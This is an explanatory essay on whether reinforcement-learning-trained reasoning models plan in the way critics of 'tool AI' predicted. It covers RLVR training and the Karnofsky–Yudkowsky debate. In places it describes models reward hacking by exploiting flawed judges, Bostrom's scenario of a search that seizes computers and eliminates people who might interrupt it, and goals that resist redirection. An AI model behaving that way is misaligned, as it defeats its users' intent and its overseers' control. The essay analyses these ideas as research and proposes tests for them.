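# Whether reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning do the planning that critics of tool AI predicted

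## How reasoning models are trained, and what tools, oracles and agents are

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Developers teach models to write useful chains of thought mainly by reinforcement learning. They let the model attempt a problem many times, score the attempts automatically, and adjust the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. OpenAI announced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* (Raschka, 2026) reports that by October 2026 almost all current language models were reasoning models or offered a reasoning mode.

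In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that people could get much of the benefit of very capable AI from "tools", programs that work out answers and show them to a person. His critics held that a program able to solve hard problems would have to search through possible plans and choose among them by their outcomes, even if it only gave answers. Nobody at the time had a general problem solver to examine. Reasoning models do solve hard problems, often by only producing text, so researchers can now check whether they do the planning that the critics described.

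### Tools, oracles and agents

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, ignore it, or change the settings and try again. If the same software were connected to the steering of a self-driving car, the car would drive the route the software picked.

The route planner is a tool because it computes and displays answers or plans and leaves people to act on them. The car is an agent because it chooses and carries out actions to bring about an outcome, in this case arriving somewhere. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions.

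Judged by its output alone, a route planner that prints "take the ring road" is both a tool and an oracle. Karnofsky distinguished the two by whether the system has goals. The oracles he had read about had goals of their own, and people would either lock them in a box or design them with great care so that they "wished" to answer helpfully. A tool, as he used the word, has no goal. An oracle is therefore defined by a restriction on its output, but to call a system a tool in his sense is also to make a claim about what happens inside it, which is much harder to check.

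Karnofsky spelled the claim out as two programs, each two lines long. Roughly, the agent's program calculates which action would maximise some quantity P, given the data, and then executes that action. The tool's program has the same first line, but its second line summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate results and the other actions that score well. Karnofsky's case for safety rests on the second line, but a critic can accept everything he says about it and still worry about the first. *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate took place, summarises the worry: most possible answers are wrong, so any method that reliably picks out the right ones is already a kind of optimisation.

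The labels describe whole systems, not the software at their core. Watson, IBM's question-answering program, was a modest agent when it played *Jeopardy!*, but Karnofsky pointed out that it could have worked as a tool by listing its top candidate answers with a score beside each. Likewise, a language model is a tool when a person reads the code it writes and decides whether to run it, and an agent when it has permission to run its own commands.

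### One round of training

Developers first pretrain a neural network on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model has broad knowledge and writes fluent text, but pretraining never scores it on whether it solved a problem.

Chain of thought began as a way of prompting language models. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that an instruction such as "think step by step" leads a model to write intermediate steps, and that the model then often does better at arithmetic and logic. The research group Epoch AI notes that, with prompting alone, models like the original GPT-4 got sharply diminishing returns from longer chains. Longer chains began to help reliably once developers rewarded models for the final answers the chains reached.

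The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open language models. In each round, the model receives a problem and writes several attempts at it, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random from the probabilities it assigns. A checking program, the verifier, gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to make the tokens in passing attempts more probable and those in failing attempts less probable. The process repeats with the updated model and the next batch of problems.

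What this procedure maximises is easy to write down. In the form given by *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), it is

J(θ) = E[ r(o, a) ], with (q, a) drawn from D and o drawn from π_θ(· | q)

Here q is a problem from the training set D, a is its reference answer, o is one attempt, and r is the reward. The policy π_θ is the model viewed as a rule that gives a probability to each next token, and θ is its parameters. E means the average, so J is the model's average score over problems and attempts. Many versions subtract a penalty when the policy drifts too far from a reference copy of the model, though the penalty can be slight. Apart from that, J depends only on whether the answer passes, with no term for making a plan or checking the work.

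### Which attempts to reinforce, and by how much

A reward of 1 means little until one knows how hard the problem was. Proximal policy optimisation, an older algorithm that *Tulu 3* still used, handles this with a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, which learns to predict from a half-finished attempt how much reward it will earn. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped the second network and compared attempts at the same problem with one another. The method goes by the name of group relative policy optimisation. For a group of G attempts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

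A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that attempt more probable, and a negative one makes them less so.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the update moves probability from the wrong attempts to the correct ones.

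More generally, if a share p of the attempts is correct, each correct attempt gets √((1 − p)/p). This is about +2.65 with one success in eight and about +0.38 with seven in eight, so a rare success is reinforced far more strongly than a routine one. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. RLVR can only reinforce successes that the model already produces at least occasionally.

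*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, notes that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all the attempts come out the same way. Some researchers have proposed leaving the division out. But problems with many failures and a few successes would then count for less, and the model may learn the most from those.

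When the reward depends only on the final result, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage. In a successful attempt, training reinforces a mistake the model later corrected as much as the step that solved the problem. In a failed attempt, it makes good steps less probable along with the bad ones. Training separates helpful steps from useless ones only over very many attempts, as the helpful ones turn up more often in those that pass. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step separately, but DeepSeek went back to scoring only outcomes for R1.

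*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-documented run of this kind, in which DeepSeek trained a first model, R1-Zero, from a base model by reinforcement learning with no worked examples of reasoning. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy with a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer during training, although the reward did not depend on length.

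Some of this comes from pretraining rather than from the rewards. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reinforcement learning behind R1 cost only about $1 million, while leading laboratories often spend tens of millions on pretraining. DeepSeek-AI says the pretraining data included a lot of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning, so the base model could produce plausible candidate solutions before the reinforcement learning began.

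### What a verifier checks

In mathematics, the verifier usually checks only the final answer. The model puts its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer, using algebra software when equal expressions can be written differently. A wrong argument that reaches the right answer therefore gets full reward. DeepSeek-AI left proofs out of R1's training data because their correctness was too hard to determine.

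For code, the verifier runs the program on test cases that the model has not seen. When the original tests for a set of competition problems were not public, DeepSeek had a language model write candidate tests, threw out those that correct programs failed, then kept only those that faulty programs failed. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so a program can pass all of them and still be wrong.

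Formal proof gives the strictest check. The model writes its proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, which accepts the proof only if every step follows by its rules. This removes the problem DeepSeek had with proofs, as long as the formal statement matches the intended claim.

All these checks are programs with fixed rules. Developers could instead train another neural network to judge the answers, but DeepSeek avoided this for reasoning tasks because models trained at large scale tend to exploit flaws in such judges. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the only failure mode RLVR has left is solutions that pass the check without being correct. That may be true, but this failure mode includes every gap between what a check measures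 and what its designers wanted.

### Spending more computation on an answer

Computation can be increased during training or when the model answers. To use more when answering, a model can write a longer chain of thought, or it can make many attempts and let some procedure choose among them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reported that accuracy rose with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the time the model spent on each problem. On the 2024 AIME, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. The o1 model solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a separately trained scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

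The ranking step is search in the plain sense of generating several candidates, assessing them, and using the assessments to decide what to try next or what to output. It could also improve results considerably. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under contest rules that allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and chose which to submit using test cases and a scoring function. It earned 213 points, whereas submitting candidates at random would have earned 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the model scored above the gold-medal threshold without a selection procedure, although the contest's grader was then doing the selecting.

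In these cases people wrote the search procedure, and anyone can read it. It fits Karnofsky's picture well, with one part that proposes options, another that scores them, and a display at the end. A single long chain of thought has no such parts. If any search happens there, it happens within one stream of tokens, and no programmer wrote it. Companies now sell this kind of computation at different levels of effort. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes the five or six reasoning effort settings that came with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models of July 2026.

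### Text that looks like search

The chains of thought read like search. In one example from R1-Zero's training, the model tries to solve the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree polynomial, breaks off with "Wait, wait", and goes back to the start to check its steps. DeepSeek found that the word "wait" suddenly became more common in the model's reflections at one point in training. OpenAI says that o1 learned to try a different approach when the current one was not working.

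The way a model's written reasoning reads is weak evidence of how the model works, partly because developers can train in the style. Before the reinforcement learning for R1, the model DeepSeek released to the public, the company fine-tuned it on thousands of examples that annotators and a language model had rewritten in a conversational, first-person style. DeepSeek warns that the vivid reasoning this produces mainly reflects its own engineering. R1-Zero had no such fine-tuning, but its reasoning is still open to the doubt that a model's written steps may not match the computation that produces its answer. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) called whether they match an open research question.

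The training process selects by outcome. It tries many attempts, checks how each turned out, and makes what worked more likely. The trained model may not do the same when it meets a new problem. Perhaps R1-Zero writes "wait" after an ugly polynomial because it has in some way predicted that its current approach will fail and another will succeed. That would be planning, which means choosing steps because of their predicted consequences for a later outcome. Or perhaps attempts with a "wait" at such points passed more often, and training produced a habit that involves no prediction. The reward would be the same in both cases, and the text might be too.

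R1 was a tool, or at most an oracle, by the definitions above when it was released. It could not use a search engine or even a calculator, and people decided what to do with its answers. The critics' argument was about how such a system arrives at its answers. A model could plan in their sense without having reward as its goal, or without having any goal beyond solving the problem it is given.

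## What critics of tool AI said about planning and hard problems

### Karnofsky's loop

Karnofsky worked out his case in 2011, in a phone call and then a month of emails with Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers who built Skype. They discussed the Singularity Institute, a research group devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. Tallinn thought well of the group, but Karnofsky had doubts about it. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is an edited record of the exchange.

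When Tallinn pressed him on where danger might enter a system that only reports, Karnofsky answered with a program. Without its programming syntax, it goes like this:

1. From the user's request, construct a function U that scores outcomes.
2. For each action a in the set A of all possible actions, predict the outcome f(a, D) from a fixed body of data D, and score it.
3. Keep the action with the highest score.
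4. Report that action to the user, along with its predicted consequences.

In one line, the program finds

a* = argmax over a in A of U(f(a, D))

that is, the action whose predicted outcome scores highest, and then displays a*. Karnofsky asked Tallinn which part worried him. In his own view only the prediction function f had to do anything beyond the powers of existing people and computers. He expected engineers to get it by understanding how the human brain predicts and running the same procedure on better hardware with more data. Computers had overtaken people at arithmetic in much this way.

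Tallinn said f was exactly what worried him, because anyone could wrap the program in a "master" loop that keeps asking for the best next action and carries it out. His example was a loop that asks which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that a program this capable would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about greedy or malicious users than about runaway loops. Tallinn also asked what an oracle would do with a really hard question, such as whether P = NP, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. It would need powerful sub-systems working towards the answer, and he asked what would stop them from causing harmful side effects. Karnofsky called this a reasonable question for someone who thinks their oracle is unsafe, but said no more about it. Later critics mostly took up this question of what a system needs in order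 to solve a hard problem.

In 2012 Karnofsky made the tool argument the second objection in his essay on the Singularity Institute. A reader reposted that objection for separate discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In it, Karnofsky guessed, without much confidence, that intelligence inherently involves considering several possible actions and scoring each one before executing any. He denied that comparing options this way is dangerous if programmers can separate the scoring from the executing.

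The argument depends on that "if". Karnofsky allowed that some routes to general AI might rule out a tool mode, such as copying a human mind as a black box. In his emails, he explained that he thought AI would more likely come from algorithms that people understood. Trial and error can produce a superhuman chess player because programmers can simulate chess perfectly, but he thought that producing general intelligence this way would require a perfect simulation of the whole world. He added that people had written most superhuman programs themselves.

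Developers built reasoning models in a way Karnofsky did not foresee, through pretraining and then trial and error on checkable problems. Nobody wrote a separate scoring step that a programmer could now disconnect from an executing step. Karnofsky's separation of the two still applies at the system's boundary with the outside world, but not within the chain of thought.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied in 2012. He pointed out that no real planner runs a loop over all possible actions, and that Google Maps certainly does not. If he had to design a route planner he would start with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of partial routes and gives each one a priority

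g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of getting from the start to junction n and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come, such as the straight-line distance to the destination. It always extends the partial route with the lowest total, so it can ignore most of the map. If h never overestimates, the finished route is the cheapest one. When this is too slow, a programmer can use weighted A*, which ranks partial routes by g(n) + w·h(n) with w greater than 1. It usually finishes sooner, but it guarantees only that the route costs at most w times the minimum. With w = 1.5, it may send a driver 15 kilometres when a 10-kilometre route exists.

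Which good-enough route the system proposes then depends on its algorithm as well as on the user's criterion. For general problem solving, Yudkowsky expected the system to find a good answer at most, and nothing close to the optimal one. That answer would depend partly on the criterion and partly on which kinds of answer the system could easily generate, so even a perfectly stated criterion would not determine it.

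Yudkowsky then turned to the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can compute exactly what a sequence of turns does to a Cube, so Karnofsky's prediction function is trivial here, and all the difficulty is in the loop. Each turn offers 18 choices, so there are 18^20, or about 1.3 × 10^25, sequences of 20 turns. A computer that tried a billion sequences a second would need about 400 million years to try them all. No known measure of distance between positions is good enough to guide the search perfectly. By Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20.

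The brain's planning ability cannot find such solutions. People found them by studying the puzzle's structure, inventing an algorithm that exploits it and running that algorithm on a cluster of computers. Yudkowsky concluded that to beat humanity's best solutions, a planner "needs to be capable of doing original computer science research" and of writing its own code. He meant writing new programs, and he pointed out that the people who solved the Cube had done this without modifying themselves.

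This is a strong answer to Karnofsky, because a faster copy of the brain's planning procedure would still fail at the Cube unless it also did research. The argument is weaker as a general law about problem solvers. Readers objected at the time that automated theorem provers had already found results that people had not, without anything like human research. The Cube passage also leaves out the possibility that the inventing might happen before anyone asks the question. Training can run through millions of attempts and leave a method in a model's parameters, which the model can then apply without inventing anything. Reasoning models may well work this way, at least some of the time.

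Yudkowsky listed four parts of Karnofsky's program that nobody had explained: a grasp of what the user wants, a model of the world, a planning element that picks a good action without trying them all, and a way of explaining the result to the user. Karnofsky had treated only the world model as hard. Language models now read requests and write explanations fluently, though perhaps not accurately. The rest of the debate is about the planning element.

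Yudkowsky's examples of things going wrong concerned how a tool AI explains its plans. Suppose someone asks Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, why they should move a pawn. The true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A designer might therefore require plans to be understandable, or score the system on how accurately the user foresees the consequences. Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example of how this could fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and dies sooner. The system has met its criteria, because its prediction was accurate and the disease is gone at no cost.

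He wrote that he was not claiming any particular failure was certain. He granted that a planner that only gives advice might be the right design, and that people might build one without any self-improvement, though he thought this unlikely. But he insisted that making such a planner safe would take nearly the same skills as making an agent safe, because the two would look much more alike inside than outside.

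### Searches that go wrong or manage themselves

In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong considered what Karnofsky's program would print. He imagined a long ranked list, full of entries such as lobotomising all humans by one method or another, that might not include any of the solutions people would like. He thought even this list would be worth having, since users could see what the tool had got wrong and correct it. But they would have to understand the plans, and the most efficient one would not come with a description of its effects. It might be to run a certain algorithm, fund a certain laboratory and email a certain politician.

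In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a form of tool AI in which the programmer specifies only a formal criterion of success and leaves the AI to find something that meets it. This is a fair description of RLVR, with the verifier as the criterion. Bostrom thought trouble could arise in the solution, which might meet the criterion in a way nobody intended, or during the search itself. A sophisticated search, he wrote, may include "provisions for managing the search process itself in an intelligent manner". It may plan which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing time, and the machine may then begin to look more like an agent than a tool. In his example, the software looks for a plan that is likely to find a solution in the time allowed, and finds one that begins by acquiring more computers and eliminating people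 who might interrupt.

Managing a search is far from seizing computers. To seize them, the software would need a model of its own hardware and of the people nearby, some means of acting on them, and a criterion that applies to its own operation as well as to the problem. A chess program that decides which line to examine next has none of these. Bostrom hedged nearly every step of his argument with "may" or "might". Because powerful tools might become agent-like without anyone planning it, he thought it better to build an agent openly, so that programmers can see what criteria determine its output.

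His argument also assumes that a powerful tool would be a search process. A system might instead turn data into an answer through one long transformation, without comparing alternatives. That might still loosely count as optimisation, but the system would have produced the answer because it was an accurate description, rather than for its effect on the world.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern applies the idea of a self-managing search to individual computations. A system that only answers questions still has to decide which parts of its input to look at, how long to keep computing, which examples to learn from and what data to ask for next. Gwern treats each of these decisions as an action with benefits and drawbacks, and argues that a system that learns to choose these actions well will outperform one that does not, even at pure question answering.

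The advantage can be large. Suppose a program has to find a cutoff on a line using points labeled by which side of the cutoff they fall on. If the points are random, it needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reduce its error to ε. A program that chooses each point can keep halving the interval that contains the cutoff, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε) labels. For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly 10 labels instead of 1,000.

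Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent that declines to act is a tool, so the best agent never does worse than the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting is useless. The proof doesn't establish how big the difference is. More importantly, "action" here is broad enough to include attention, the mechanism with which a neural network weighs parts of its own input, and nearly every current language model has one. The argument gives good reason to expect reasoning models to learn how to use their thinking time, but much less reason to expect them to seek anything outside the problem.

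The essay also discusses what people will choose to build. If a human's approval takes up half the time of each trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of trading, so the firm has a motive to remove the human. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2012, that computers reallocate memory without their owners' permission. These pressures could turn every tool into an agent whether or not it plans internally, so they do not help answer the question about planning.

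Eric Drexler argued in 2017 that high ability need not bring agency, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). He thought AI tools could take over more and more of AI research and development until the whole process was superhumanly intelligent, even though none of its parts was an agent. The review adds that a system of tools might still acquire the properties of an agent when none of the tools has them.

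### Outcome pumps

Yudkowsky restated the critics' case in 2021, after language models had appeared, in a long written dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He described the problems he had in mind as searches for states that get a high score when one function gives their results and a second function scores those results. This has the same form as Karnofsky's U(f(a, D)). But Yudkowsky now put far less weight on how the search happens. He preferred to talk about "outcome pumps", meaning anything that reliably brings about some outcome, by whatever mechanism. His example was an imaginary time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. It has no mind and considers nothing, but it would be at least as dangerous as a clever planner with the same aim.

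Ngo asked about a planner that works only on hypothetical situations and writes its plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky agreed that such a design made sense and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He said that if someone described the real situation to it as though it were hypothetical, it would become the dangerous kind of planner without any internal change. He accepted that printing a plan differs from executing it, but he thought the difference came to one line of code, and it alarmed him that someone could easily add it. Karnofsky had based his case on the same difference, but he was reassured because a programmer could easily leave that line out.

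Ngo also suggested that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about the world. Yudkowsky answered that human mathematics is full of goals, since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. But he conceded that a "shallow mind" that had memorised huge numbers of proof patterns might, with a deep enough search, prove something like the abc conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory. He was not sure it would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out. He expected even this system to need an outer framework, like that of the game-playing program AlphaZero, to direct the search, which is a claim that can be tested.

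One of Yudkowsky's examples bears on the doubt about why R1-Zero writes "wait". When a cat fails to catch a mouse, small parts of its brain adjust. Later the cat may look up the adjusted patterns without searching, and these all point towards catching the mouse because past successes and failures shaped them. Yudkowsky regarded the cat as a partial, imperfect case of the same thing, and granted that this makes the search harder to locate. But RLVR also selects behaviour by its outcomes, so if a search in the training history is enough, every reasoning model trained this way counts as searching, however it works. The claim that hard problems require search can be tested on a trained model only if the search has to happen while the model is working on the new problem.

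### Long tasks and wanting

By 2023 language models could do a great deal but showed little sign of wanting anything, and people had begun to ask when those who had predicted agents would admit their mistake. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, and that this was more or less the same fact as their not wanting things. He defined wanting by behaviour, so that a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He argued that a long project in the real world runs into more surprises than anyone can plan for, so a system that succeeds at such projects must keep returning to its target. He added, with what he admitted was even less argument, that the target need not be the one its developers trained it to pursue.

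Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, objected that a system can be good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. If it answers just as well when asked about Y, it has a general skill at connecting actions with consequences, and the user decides what to apply it to. Under Soares's definition, an obedient assistant wants whatever its instructions mention. Christiano replied that arguments about AI risk depend on a stronger kind of wanting, one that people can neither control nor test for. He also thought that the models' growing success at longer tasks was already evidence against Soares.

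Christiano still expected trouble, for another reason. He thought a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to want reward itself or something closely tied to it, and more so as it becomes more capable. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, defended Soares by arguing that people should first settle whether success at long tasks goes with wanting, and only then ask whether they can see and control what a system wants. That order is sensible, but it leaves Soares with a claim that he called almost tautological, and on his definition it nearly is. The substantive part of the claim is that the wants will persist when people try to change them, and that does not follow from the definition.

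Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explained in the same discussion why the agents of 2023 seemed reassuring. People wrote the outer program that held the long-term objective, and the language model inside did short pieces of work, like an employee whose manager does all the long-term planning. He added that agents would no longer be reassuring in this way if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning and most of the agents' power came from that, instead of from imitating people or from human engineering. OpenAI announced o1 within a year. Developers have done a lot of reinforcement learning since, but it is harder to say whether most of the models' power comes from it, because R1-Zero's gains drew on reasoning that was already in its pretraining data.

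### Five claims that evidence can bear on

Participants in the 2023 discussion never settled what would count as evidence. One predicted that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers preferred to a random bookshop novel at least half the time, while remaining about as "tool-like" as GPT-4, but admitted to having no definition of "tool-like" that Soares would accept.

The critics' position contains several claims, and a result can support one without affecting the others. For example, a model that finds a new algorithm has invented a method, but that doesn't make it more likely to resist a change of instructions. The claims below are worded slightly more firmly than some critics put them, so that evidence could show them to be false.

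| Claim | Who made it, and in what words | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Search.** Hard problems can be solved only by selecting among many candidates according to their outcomes. | Karnofsky, tentatively, in 2012: intelligence involves "considering multiple possible actions" and scoring each. Yudkowsky in 2021: hard problems are about "searching for states" that score well. | While working on new problems, models compare options by their predicted results, and do worse when something blocks the comparison. | Models solve new and hard problems in a single pass, with no comparison of options in their text or their internals. |
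| **2. Invention of methods.** A system that beats human solutions must invent its own methods and write its own code. | Yudkowsky in 2012: it must be capable of "original computer science research" and "writing its own code". | Models beat the best human results with methods that people did not give them. | Models beat the best human results by applying known methods faster or more widely. |
| **3. Managed search.** A strong solver will direct its own search intelligently and so resemble an agent inside. | Bostrom in 2014: the search may manage itself "in an intelligent manner". Gwern in 2016: choosing what to compute is a kind of action. | Models shift effort between approaches according to how promising each one is, and changing their estimate changes what they try next. | Models follow fixed habits whatever their progress, or a program written by people does the directing. |
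| **4. Unintended solutions.** A strong search will find answers that meet the stated criterion in ways its users did not want. | Armstrong, replying to Karnofsky: the "nice solutions" might not be on the list. Bostrom in 2014: the search may stumble on an "unorthodox idea". | Models pass checks in ways that defeat the purpose of the task, and stronger optimisation against an imperfect check makes this more common. | Solutions stay within what users intended as optimisation gets stronger, even when the checks have gaps. |
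| **5. Persistent pursuit.** A system that succeeds at long tasks in a changing world will behave as if it wants outcomes. | Soares in 2023: it "keeps reorienting towards some target" whatever the obstacle. | The models that do best at long tasks also hold to an outcome through obstacles. For the stronger version that Christiano asked for, they hold to it when people try to redirect them. | Models succeed at long tasks without returning to a target after setbacks. Against the stronger version, they drop or change the target as soon as their instructions change. |

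## What it takes to count as planning or as having a goal

The claim that a system plans can be about what it achieves or how it works. A behavioural test checks whether the system reaches the same outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles. A structural test checks whether it represents possible outcomes internally and uses them to choose its steps. The critics of tool AI drew on both ideas. Soares defines wanting purely by behaviour, while Karnofsky describes a structure, a program that predicts outcomes and scores them.

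### Outcome pumps and consequentialists

A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue with Ngo distinguishes outcome pumps from consequentialists. An outcome pump is effective at bringing about an outcome, compared with what observers think could have happened instead. A consequentialist chooses actions based on the consequences it expects. Any competent consequentialist is an outcome pump. The reader took the critics' more substantial claim to be the converse, that any outcome pump must be a consequentialist, and noted that fires and black holes look like counterexamples. A fire, for example, turns a forest to ash from almost any starting point, but it doesn't choose actions based on expected consequences.

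Yudkowsky asked the reader to set aside consequentialists and talk only about powerful outcome pumps, writing, "Understand the work before understanding the engines." An engineer can calculate the work needed to lift a load without knowing what kind of engine will lift it, and Yudkowsky thought nearly every important idea was already present in the work. The reader suspected that physicists had developed their concept of work by thinking about actual engines.

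Yudkowsky's advice makes sense for someone who wants to know what a powerful system would do to the world. It helps less in deciding whether reasoning models plan, because that depends on how the models work internally. The reader also cited a question from Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at Soares's institute, about whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture. Until that question is answered, good results on hard problems don't establish how a model got them.

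*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth's character argues that the plans themselves are dangerous. Most plans that would cure cancer involve gathering power, he says, so an oracle that only lists working plans would list mostly dangerous ones. A commenter replaced "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster". The argument then has the same structure but clearly fails, so any danger must depend on something particular to the task. Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard the task is and how isolated it is from the real world.

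### Three ways to reach 24

A small puzzle illustrates the two tests. The player must make 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6, using each number once, with any of the four basic operations and brackets. There are 24 orders for the numbers, 64 ways to choose three operations and 5 ways to place the brackets, which gives 7,680 expressions. Exactly one of them works: 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4). Chen's *CS224R DFP Final Report* describes Countdown, a similar puzzle in which the target varies, as a training task for language models.

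Here are three solvers that could find it.

(a) A program computes all 7,680 expressions and prints the one that equals 24.

(b) A trained network maps the four numbers straight to an answer. In the extreme case, the network is just a lookup table. Playing cards numbered 1 to 13 give only 1,820 different hands, so a table with one line per hand is enough to play perfectly.

(c) A language model writes out its attempts. It calculates that 6 × 4 is 24, but finds no way to use up the 1 and the 3. It tries to make 8 from 1, 4 and 6, so that it can multiply by 3, and fails. Then it tries dividing 6 by a quarter, and calculates that 1 − 3/4 is a quarter.

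| Solver | Behavioural test | Structural test |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Exhaustive search | Passes for any four numbers, and for any target once someone changes one constant. | Passes. It works out what each expression gives and selects by the result. |
| (b) Learned rule | Passes on the hands it has learned, but may fail if the target or the rules change. | Fails, unless a search during training counts. |
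| (c) Written chain | Passes if it usually recovers from dead ends. | Passes if the written results determine what the model tries next. |

All three print the same expression, so a tester cannot tell them apart by their results alone. The tester could vary the target from 1 to 100, but a table with 182,000 lines would cover those cases too. If the tester keeps adding variations, the table needed becomes too large to be believable. Even then, the system might be using a general rule it learned in training, without searching when it gets a new puzzle.

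The word "unless" in the table reflects a disagreement about whether past selection counts. Somebody may have filled in the 1,820 lines by running program (a), and the reader's definition of a consequentialist allowed for selection in a system's past. As with Yudkowsky's cat, counting past selection would mean that every model trained by RLVR passes automatically, so the structural test is useful only if it is limited to selection during the new puzzle.

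Solver (c) is the interesting case for reasoning models. The network might produce each line from a learned habit, such as trying a fraction after two dead ends. The text as a whole would still contain a search, because it would include combinations, their results and further attempts that depend on those results. Alternatively, the network might have had the answer from the start and written the failed attempts because its training rewarded text of that kind.

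An experimenter can try to separate these cases by editing the text. Suppose the edited chain wrongly states that 1, 4 and 6 can make 8. A model that relies on its written results should then multiply 8 by 3 and output that it has finished. A model that already had the answer should still print 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4). A model might also detect the error, so one edit proves little, but a pattern across many edits would be informative. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, call for systematic observation and perturbation of AI agents in general, because most evaluations record only how well an agent performed.

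### What a capable agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an internal model of how its environment responds to its actions.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which every state is reachable from every other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the whole state and chooses without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

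Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 at depth 101 and at most about 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Better agents, and agents that can handle longer goals, reveal more accurate models.

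The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose the agent must take action a in state s 100 times, returning to s after each attempt. It can aim for s′ to follow at most r times or more than r times, and its first move commits it to one of these. If s′ follows 30% of the time, a perfect agent chooses "more than r" when r is 29 or less and "at most r" when r is 30 or more. The value of r at which it switches reveals the 30% probability. An imperfect agent switches near that value, which is why the bound depends on δ.

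Richens and colleagues tested this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

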